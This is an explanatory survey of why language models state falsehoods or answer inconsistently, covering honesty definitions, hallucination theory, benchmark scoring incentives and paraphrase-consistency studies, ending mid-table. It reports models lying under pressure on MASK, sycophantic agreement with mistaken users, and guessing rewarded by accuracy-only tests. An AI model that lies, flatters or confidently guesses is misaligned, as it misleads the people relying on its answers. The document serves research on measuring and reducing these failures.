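# What makes language models truthful or untruthful, consistent or inconsistent, and how the causes are investigated

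## Truthfulness, consistency and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers train it on a very large body of text, then train it further into an assistant that answers questions. These assistants get most everyday matters right, but they also state falsehoods just as fluently, agree with users who are mistaken, and answer the same question differently depending on its wording. Researchers try to find out which parts of the training or the network produce these failures.

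For *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also confidently gave three different wrong dates for his birthday. Rewording the dissertation question ("What was Kalai's thesis called?") could easily produce a fourth title.

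Such an answer could have at least five causes. The title may have appeared too rarely in the training text for the model to retain it, or not at all. The model may have learned a wrong title from a web page. It may have stored the right title but fail to retrieve it from this wording of the question, though it would from another. Later training may have rewarded a specific guess over "I don't know". Or the model may have learned to please users, which matters most when the user suggests a title in the question. A single wrong answer looks the same in all five cases. But three different titles point towards guessing, because a model that had learned one wrong title would probably repeat it.

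### Truth and belief

The usual vocabulary comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who defined three properties of a system by what follows from its making or believing a statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

Whether an honest system is truthful therefore depends on whether its beliefs are true. In a call for research proposals on the subject, Evans illustrated the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a system that believes the Earth is flat. If it says so, it is honest but untruthful. If it says the Earth is round to do better on a science quiz, it is truthful but dishonest. In practice truthfulness comes in degrees, since nobody who says much is always right. A system that says nothing is trivially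 truthful and honest, whatever it believes, so any measure of truthfulness has to record how often the system declines to answer.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard because outsiders could check it. It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something, and a rule that required only honesty would allow systems that had come to believe convenient falsehoods. But belief is harder to set aside when investigating causes. Researchers need to know whether the model had the right title stored to distinguish a gap in knowledge from a failure of training to bring that knowledge out.

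*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the benchmark treats the model as having no belief on the matter. This definition is a rule for sorting answers, not a claim about whether machines have beliefs in the human sense, and it works well enough to distinguish four kinds of falsehood.

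The simplest cause of false answers is ignorance, when the model has no stable belief and answers anyway. The result is usually called hallucination, a word OpenAI applies to any plausible but false statement from a language model. Evans's call for proposals uses it more narrowly, for falsehoods that arise because the model has failed to capture the patterns of its training text. An imitative falsehood arises when the model has captured those patterns and so repeats false claims that people write. Evans and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 (2020), which would say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The benchmark TruthfulQA tests for imitative falsehoods. Fitting the training text more closely should correct hallucinations in Evans's sense, but not imitative falsehoods.

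Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied view even though it is false or unsound. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. The two overlap when a model answers correctly in a neutral setting and then agrees with a mistaken user against its own belief. But the model may instead treat the user's confident claim as evidence and change its belief, in which case its answer is false but honest. To avoid this ambiguity, Ren and colleagues kept phrases like "new evidence suggests" out of their test prompts.

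Unlike Ren and colleagues, Evans and colleagues used "lie" to mean a false statement that some process has selected because it benefits the speaker, whatever the speaker believes. That definition suits regulation, but Ren and colleagues' definition is more useful for tracing causes because it identifies cases where the truth was available and the model output something else.

### Forms of inconsistency

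A model is consistent to the degree that it gives compatible answers to inputs that call for the same answer. These inputs may be differently worded questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's seat of government?", or the same question in English and Swahili. Consistency also covers producing an answer and then judging it, so a model that writes "Sydney" and afterwards marks "Sydney" as wrong is inconsistent. It extends to logically linked questions as well. For example, a model that names Canberra as the Australian capital should not then place the capital on the coast.

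The remaining form of inconsistency occurs even when the input stays the same. The program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Researchers need to measure this variation before they draw strong conclusions about the other forms. If a model gives three different titles for a dissertation when the same prompt is repeated, getting three different titles from three paraphrases is not evidence that the paraphrasing changed its answers.

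If a model gives two incompatible answers to a question with a single right answer, at least one is wrong, so a tester can detect an error without knowing the right answer. Even perfectly consistent answers can be false, because a model that has firmly learned a falsehood will repeat it every time.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining fits the network to a large body of text. At every position, the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. This objective doesn't measure whether the text is true. As OpenAI points out, the text has no true-or-false labels, so the network learns only from examples of fluent language. It still learns many facts, because a true continuation is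 often the most likely one. Facts that follow no pattern, such as a pet's birthday in OpenAI's example, are harder to learn. This stage produces the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, but the training text consists of prompts paired with example answers. The objective rewards the model for reproducing each answer token by token, so it favors true answers only to the extent that the writers of the examples got them right. If an example contains a fact that the base model never learned, the model is still rewarded for stating it.

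Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer y to prompt x a higher score r(x, y). The developer then trains the language model to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its SFT version. Raters may well care about truth, and Evans lists it as one of several criteria they can apply, but the objective reflects only their judgement of it. A false answer that no rater catches therefore scores as well as a true one, and one that the rater already believes may score better.

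Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares a final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The reward therefore directly measures correctness, at least for what the program checks. The program usually doesn't check the claims a model makes before its final answer, and it needs known solutions or tests, which limits the method mostly to mathematics, code and similar material. A program that only marks answers right or wrong also gives full reward to a lucky guess and none to "I don't know".

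### Counting right, wrong and unanswered

The standard example of a factual test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers built and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that should not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If C, W and N are the shares of correct, wrong and unattempted questions, then accuracy is C, the abstention rate is N, and the error rate among attempted answers is W / (C + W).

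SimpleQA's error rates don't represent ordinary use, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are faulty. Whether a response counts as an error or an abstention depends on the grader's instructions. Under the original rules, a response that names the right footballer but adds that another man scored too is incorrect, even with a hedge such as "perhaps". *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later revision, counts a hedged response that offers several candidates and commits to none as not attempted. A model's measured error rate can therefore fall because the grading changed, even if its answers stayed the same.

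Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models independently of their developers, uses the same three-way logic in a newer test, *AA-Omniscience*. The test has 6,000 questions in areas such as law, health and software, and its headline figure is a net score of C − W, on a scale from −100 to 100. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has the newest results. The table lists two of its leading models alongside an older pair that OpenAI tested on SimpleQA. The full breakdown for the two newer models is calculated from their published scores, so those figures are approximate.

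| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

In each pair, the more accurate model makes far more errors. OpenAI's o4-mini is two points more accurate than the other model in its pair but gets nearly three times as many questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the v1.1 list, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a better net score, 54 against 46, because it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

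The column in these tables that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate is easy to misread. It divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, W / (W + N), with partial answers counted in N. Claude Fable 5.1 scores near 69%, although only about a quarter of its attempted answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the v1.1 list, 4%, but is not in the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and left about half or more unanswered. Whether that is good behaviour depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

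Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026 the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' list was GPT-5.5 with 57%, but its net score was only 20, which means it got roughly 37% wrong and left 6% unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the original question set in September with a net score of 44. The v1.1 questions are harder for most models, so scores on the two sets are not exactly comparable, and if anything the change hides some of the progress.

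The same tension appears within one developer's product line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model's accuracy on the public part of AA-Omniscience was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its hallucination rate 6% higher. Both rose because Opus 5 attempts more questions. All of these tests are closed-book, so an assistant with web search will make different errors, and probably fewer on questions like these.

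### Counting agreement and lies

The basic measure of consistency is pairwise agreement. A tester puts each question in k wordings, compares every pair of answers, and reports the share of pairs that match. If three of five wordings yield one answer and the other two yield a different one, four of the ten pairs match and agreement is 40%. Testers also need to report accuracy and abstention, since a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 100% on agreement.

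Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1, which draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the network assigns, and measured how often the most common answer came up. In every model tested, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, the frequency of an answer roughly equalled its chance of being correct. Disagreement between runs is therefore a fair sign that a model is unsure, even when each answer sounds certain.

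A test of honesty must separate what a model knows from what it is willing to say, and MASK is designed to do this. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The tester first gives the model a pressure prompt, a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some goal. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds, which include invented statistics, continuations of drafts that already contain a falsehood, and requests for disinformation. The tester then asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model converts each response into a value for the proposition. A program then measures honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with the belief shown in its other answers, and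 accuracy by comparing that belief with the known answer.

Ren and colleagues found lie rates from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) among ten prominent models of early 2025. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The second correlation is somewhat suspect because the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and a model with no consistent belief cannot lie by this definition. Weak models may therefore score as more honest because they know little. Some prompts also contain a more or less open request for a falsehood, and a model that complies may be obeying more than showing a tendency to deceive. Human labels agreed with the automated lie metric on 86.4% of a checked sample, which is decent but leaves room for error when models have similar scores.

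Anthropic reports in its system card that Opus 5 lies slightly more often on the public part of MASK than Claude Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models compared. The card also mentions a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An answer given with false confidence can be dishonest even when it is true, and SimpleQA would still mark it correct.

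### What counts as a cause

A factor causes a failure if changing only that factor changes how often the failure occurs. Researchers call such a change an intervention. Hardly any of the figures above come from interventions. OpenAI has not published all the differences between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, so we can't tell from their error rates which difference mattered. In its account of how it trained Opus 5, Anthropic describes all of post-training (everything after pretraining) in one general sentence. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in honesty come from design decisions and fine-tuning, which is plausible, but their evidence is a correlation across models from several companies.

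A stage of training creates a failure if models show it after that stage and would not have shown it otherwise. It strengthens an existing failure if it raises the failure rate. It leaves the failure in place if the rate stays the same, even though a different version of the stage could have lowered it. Measuring a model before and after the stage is not enough to distinguish these cases, because any further training changes a model somewhat, and a base model, which only continues text, needs a different kind of prompt from an assistant. The clean comparison is between two runs of the same stage, with and without the suspected cause.

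OpenAI argues that pretraining gives rise to errors about arbitrary facts, and that later stages should remove them but do not fully do so because common tests reward guessing. On this account, the tests help hallucinations persist but do not directly cause them. The claim that later training also makes hallucination worse is separate and needs its own experiment.

An error can also have more than one cause. If Kalai's dissertation appeared often enough in the pretraining text, the chatbot should give the right title. If the text stayed the same but training rewarded the model for admitting ignorance, it should say that it does not know. Either change would remove the false title, so the missing fact and the habit of guessing are both causes of it, and there is no sensible way to say what percentage of the error each one caused.

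## What theory says about errors and guessing

*Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, treats both the missing fact and the habit of guessing mathematically. It proves that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even if its training text contains none. Its claim that tests sustain guessing rests more on argument than on proof. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises both parts for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

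### From writing to judging

A language model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from an error-free text. But either would be a poor model of how people write, and the proof that a base model has to make errors relies on the fact that pretraining fits a model to how people write.

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible strings, which excludes gibberish. They divide it into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of strings in each. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The base model is a second distribution, p̂, fitted to samples from p. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a string drawn from p̂ is in E.

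They then consider a different task, which they call "Is it valid?" (IIV). Half of the test strings come from p and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A classifier has to tell them apart. A base model can serve as this classifier without any more training, because it already gives every string a probability. The rule is to label a string x valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The share of test strings that this rule labels wrongly is err_iiv. The theorem links the two error rates:

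err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Let T be the set of strings to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model's output falls in T and how often real text does.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is labelling a false string valid. The model gives each such string a probability above 1/|E|, while the string appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so these strings add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is labelling a valid string false. If real text falls below the threshold with probability b, these strings add b/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model's own output falls below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E|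 of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. So the model produces false strings below the threshold with probability at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

So a model that writes like its training text will write some false strings if it can't tell them from true ones. The theorem also lets researchers apply what they know about why classifiers fail. One reason is that the model is the wrong kind for the task. OpenAI gives the example of a trigram model, common in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike, and it will be wrong on these prompts at least half the time, however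 much text it has seen.

Counting letters is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although there is only one. The model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Neither this example nor the earlier one involves a fact missing from the training text.

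### Why base models tend to be calibrated

The bound is useless when δ is large, which is why the two error-free models don't violate it. If the training text has answers to 90% of questions and "I don't know" for the rest, a model that always outputs "I don't know" has a δ of 0.9. For a model that only repeats its training text, δ is roughly the share of real text missing from that training text.

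Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose 30% of a model's output falls in T but only 20% of real text does. Multiplying the probability of every string in T by a factor slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the pretraining loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to this factor. If δ is not zero, the loss can still fall, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment and that training has come close to a minimum. Both assumptions are reasonable for large models. OpenAI's calibration measurements on GPT-4 before reinforcement learning are consistent with the argument.

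A small δ is a weak form of calibration and little evidence of quality, since a model that gave every plausible string the same probability would have a δ of zero. A small δ also differs from calibration in the everyday sense. An assistant that says "I don't know" exactly when it doesn't know is well calibrated about its own knowledge, but it poorly imitates text in which people usually state the answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that a model that has learned to avoid hallucinations should be poorly calibrated in their sense. The bound explains errors in base models, and it loosens as later training moves the model away from the distribution of its training text.

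### Facts that appear once

The best-known consequence concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, where 200 of these statements concern people whose birthday appears only once and the other 800 repeat the birthdays of better-known people. The singleton rate is then 200/1,000, or 20%, and the result implies that a calibrated base model should get the birthday wrong at least about 20% of the time.

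Those 200 people matter because they indicate how many others the text has missed. The model may have memorised their 200 birthdays perfectly, and its errors need not be about them. If one of the 1,000 statements is set aside at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 never mention that person's birthday, so about 20% of new birthday statements should also concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This is Alan Turing's estimate of the "missing mass", the probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample.

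For an unseen person, the best the model can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error, including the true one. When the model writes a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, which gives an overall error rate of about 19.9%.

The exact theorem is more cautious. With N training statements and a singleton rate sr, and with a probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate on birthdays satisfies:

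err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for bad luck in sampling. At N = 1,000 it is about 2.4, so the formal bound is below zero and the example only illustrates the reasoning. With a million statements and the same 20% singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% if δ is zero, and with 100 million it is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in the last case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

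The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the text mentioned 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 of them five times each, there would be 4,200 statements, and the singleton rate would be 200/4,200, or just under 5%.

This result generalises an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). They noted that a model that gives every string some probability has some chance of hallucinating, so they asked how often it would. Their answer was also the share of facts seen once, minus a term for miscalibration, but their analysis didn't include prompts or "I don't know" responses, which the later paper added.

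The singleton rate fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear over and over in training data, but it does not explain invented references. Publication titles appear on scholars' web pages and CVs and in other people's bibliographies, so few should appear only once, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, counting how often a fact appears will miss some causes of factual errors.

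### Testing and extending the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether the singleton rate and miscalibration affect hallucination in practice. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others to control how many appeared only once, and trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements at a time. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

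That is half of what one would expect from the singleton rate alone. It is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns say they used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it, and that the size of the effects varied a lot between kinds of models. A lower bound is hard to confirm by experiment because many other theories would also predict a rising line.

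Their second experiment is better evidence about causes. They kept the singleton rate fixed and repeated some of the training examples, as few as 5% of the total, to make the model overconfident about them. This cut hallucinations by up to 40% without making the models less accurate. When they fine-tuned transformer models on short biographies, the drop was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. So, as the theory predicts, a model can hallucinate less by fitting the distribution of the text less well. The published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, apparently Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by people unconnected to the theory would be useful.

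Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that a model cannot avoid hallucination entirely just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. All the training statements in their setting are true, so any hallucination requires some innovation. They also prove that, with high probability, a model that produces new statements will produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

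The proof keeps two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala. The first, that true statements are rare among all possible statements, is plausible. The second is that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This describes strangers' birthdays reasonably well but arithmetic poorly, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen. The result therefore applies to facts that a model can't work out, and for these it considerably strengthens the original bound.

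### When the other assumptions fail

Real training text contains many falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text to show that models would hallucinate even with perfect data. They expect real error rates to be higher because models also copy mistakes, which is very likely true, but they give no formula for the increase. Their theorem therefore doesn't specifically cover these copied mistakes, known as imitative falsehoods, and researchers have to look for them in the training text itself.

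Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does little to fix the problem, and the theorem already allows for such examples. A calibrated base model learns to answer "I don't know" to a given question about as often as that answer appears in the text. But the people who wrote the text were reporting their own ignorance, which has little to do with which facts the model has retained. The model has to learn in later training to depart from the text and abstain when it hasn't retained the answer.

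Web search makes a bigger difference. OpenAI notes that its general reduction makes no assumption about architecture and covers models with search. But the proof of the birthday result relies on the model's output not depending on the true date if that date never appeared in training, which no longer holds when the model can look up the date. The singleton rate of the pretraining text therefore no longer sets a minimum error rate for questions that a search can settle. Search will not help with counting letters or with questions whose answers nobody has published.

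The birthday result also assumes that each fact is independent of the others and that there is only one way to write it. Many real facts are partly predictable. A name may suggest where someone was born, so a model can sometimes do better than a random guess. The theory counts a long answer as one error no matter how many mistakes it contains. A biography with one false date therefore counts the same as one that is false throughout, although a reader would much prefer the first.

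### What "inevitable" means

Several other theorems are often cited as proof that hallucination is inevitable, but that claim means something quite different in each. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used computability theory, the study of what any program can do in principle. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists their three theorems, which rest on diagonalisation. We can list all possible language models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and list all questions too. We can then define a world in which the correct answer to the first question differs from M₁'s answer, the correct answer to the second differs from both M₁'s and M₂'s answers, and so on. Each model is then wrong on every question from its own number onwards, which is infinitely many questions.

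"Inevitable" here means that for any such list of models, there is some possible set of truths on which every model fails infinitely often. The proof constructs those truths from the models' answers in order to make them fail. The theorem doesn't show that our world resembles the constructed one, and it gives no error rate for the questions people ask.

There are two published objections to these theorems. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts them as mathematics but rejects their definitions as too restrictive, since a model could avoid many of the supposedly unavoidable errors by answering "I don't know". It also reports a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. This is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, because users may almost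 never ask the questions a model must get wrong, even if there are infinitely many of them. Computability theory therefore does not explain why hallucinations would be common in practice.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility theorem. It also describes how Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argued for the same conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's theorems on the limits of proof and computation. The usefulness of any such result depends on whether it gives an error rate, and for which questions.

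Das and Srivastava summarise an encouraging result from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024). A learner sees valid strings from an unknown language, with no examples of errors and no feedback, and has to produce new valid strings. A 1967 result showed that the learner can't in general identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which everything it generates is valid.

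Avoiding errors can limit a model's breadth, the range of valid answers it can give. Suppose a learner has seen the numbers 4, 8 and 20. The rule might be "multiples of 4" or "even numbers". The learner can safely continue with 16, but if it sticks to multiples of 4 and the rule was "even numbers", it will miss half of the valid answers. With only two candidate rules, more examples would soon show which is right, but for some infinite families of rules the learner can never be sure. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied this trade-off. According to OpenAI, these works show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer who accepts a narrower model can therefore have one that makes no errors.

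"Why Language Models Hallucinate", which proves the classification theorem, argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and specifically for those that are calibrated and face facts they can't learn. Its counterexample to any broader claim is a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program would be a very limited assistant, so the practical question is how much usefulness a developer has to give up for each error avoided, which none of these theorems establishes.

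### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain, so the theory also has to explain why assistants still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. They were looking for "Production Guild of Great Britain", but all three chatbots made up other answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Their explanation is that most tests, like the simplest RLVR programs, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q points on average, so any guess that could be right is better than abstaining. The original paper calls the proof of this trivial.

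A penalty for wrong answers changes this. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain, although the same guess would earn 0.6 under ordinary scoring. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1, and AA-Omniscience uses this rule for its net score. Some human exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

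OpenAI examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues infer that developers who use such scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models will end up with models that guess. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric.

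The *Nature* paper tests how this would affect a developer's incentives. It applies a simple method for reducing hallucinations to four leading models from late 2025. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question without and with this method.

| Scoring rule | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
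|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rule not stated | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Penalty of 1, rule not stated | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| No penalty, rule stated | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Penalty of 1, rule stated | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the method lowers every model's score. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it raises every score, even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. So most of the benefit comes from penalising errors, and stating the rule matters mainly because accuracy scoring would otherwise discourage developers from using the method. The third row makes the method look somewhat better than it is. When there was no penalty and the prompt stated this, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead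 of abstaining, which is a different method.

The results at higher penalties fit the incentive account less well. When the prompt set a threshold equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more, but without the two-answer method all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. A model that guessed only because guessing raised its expected score should have stopped when the penalty made guessing lower it. These models either misjudged their chances of being right or had a tendency to answer that the instruction didn't override. Training on tests that reward guessing could have produced such a tendency, but so could other things, including example answers that never include "I don't know".

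Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test with a hidden rule is closer to ordinary use. More seriously, their experiment changes the prompt and the scoring but not the training. It shows that accuracy scores would lead a developer to reject a useful method, but it doesn't show that developers have done so or that this is why today's models guess. Developers can also reward abstention in training regardless of what public leaderboards measure, and Gemini 4 Carbon's cautious results on AA-Omniscience suggest that some already do. To find out how much scoring contributes, researchers need to compare two training runs that differ only in whether they reward guessing.

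## Asking the same question in different ways

Comparing two training runs is expensive, and people outside the company that built a model usually can't do it, but anyone can reword a question. If the model and its settings stay fixed and only the wording changes, any difference in the answer comes from the wording. A rewording test is therefore an intervention on the prompt, not on the training, so it shows what an answer depends on but not how the model came to depend on it.

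### Fill-in-the-blank tests

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) began this line of work. It introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth, with about nine ways to state each relation. The researchers tested BERT and related models, which are older networks that fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. They put a name into each pattern, left a blank for the answer, and counted how often two patterns for the same relation produced the same word. They made the task easier by allowing only answers of the right kind, such as places for a birthplace.

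The best model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to only 61% of the pairs of paraphrases. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but it completed the "native to" version with Madagascar and the "-born person" version with Luxembourg. It got 48% of the facts right with the standard pattern, 66% with at least one pattern, and 30% with every pattern. It was also more consistent on facts it got right with at least one pattern (65%) than on the others (48%).

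More training data generally makes models more consistent, with one exception. Elazar and colleagues tested a series of models that differed mainly in how much text they were trained on, and agreement was 37% after a million tokens, 30% after ten million and 51% after a billion. The million-token model was also a smaller network, which may explain why it scored higher than the ten-million-token model. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) fine-tuned models from the same series for reasoning tasks and found that accuracy and consistency both rose steadily with the amount of pretraining text.

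### Stable averages, unstable answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to assistants that answer in their own words. It covered 13 models, none newer than spring 2025, on four benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

The researchers first had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases of each question that varied its structure or tone. A program discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same thing, and a separate model checked that each version implied the other. The researchers kept only paraphrases that passed both checks. The models being tested answered with deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so random variation between runs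 could not change an answer. Finally, the researchers compared the answers question by question.

Average accuracy can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers ten questions in two wordings. It gets questions 1 to 7 right with the first wording and questions 4 to 10 right with the second. Its accuracy is 70% both times, but three right answers have become wrong and three wrong answers have become right. Six of the ten results have changed, and the model is right in both wordings on only four questions.

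Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, showed a similar pattern on TruthfulQA. It got 16.9% of the questions right in their original wording, and its most common result across the wordings was also right for 16.9%. Yet the most common result differed from the original one for 23% of the questions. The published rates imply that 22 of the 385 questions went from right to not right and 22 went the other way, which is about 11% of the total. The other 12% moved between a wrong answer and "I don't know", so the share of changed results on this test overstates how often correctness changed. The even smaller Qwen-3 0.6B also changed its result on 23% of questions in MATH-500, but that test has no separate label for abstentions, so every change was between right and wrong.

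The table shows results for two OpenAI models. "Not right" includes abstentions, and "most wordings" refers to the most common result across the whole set.

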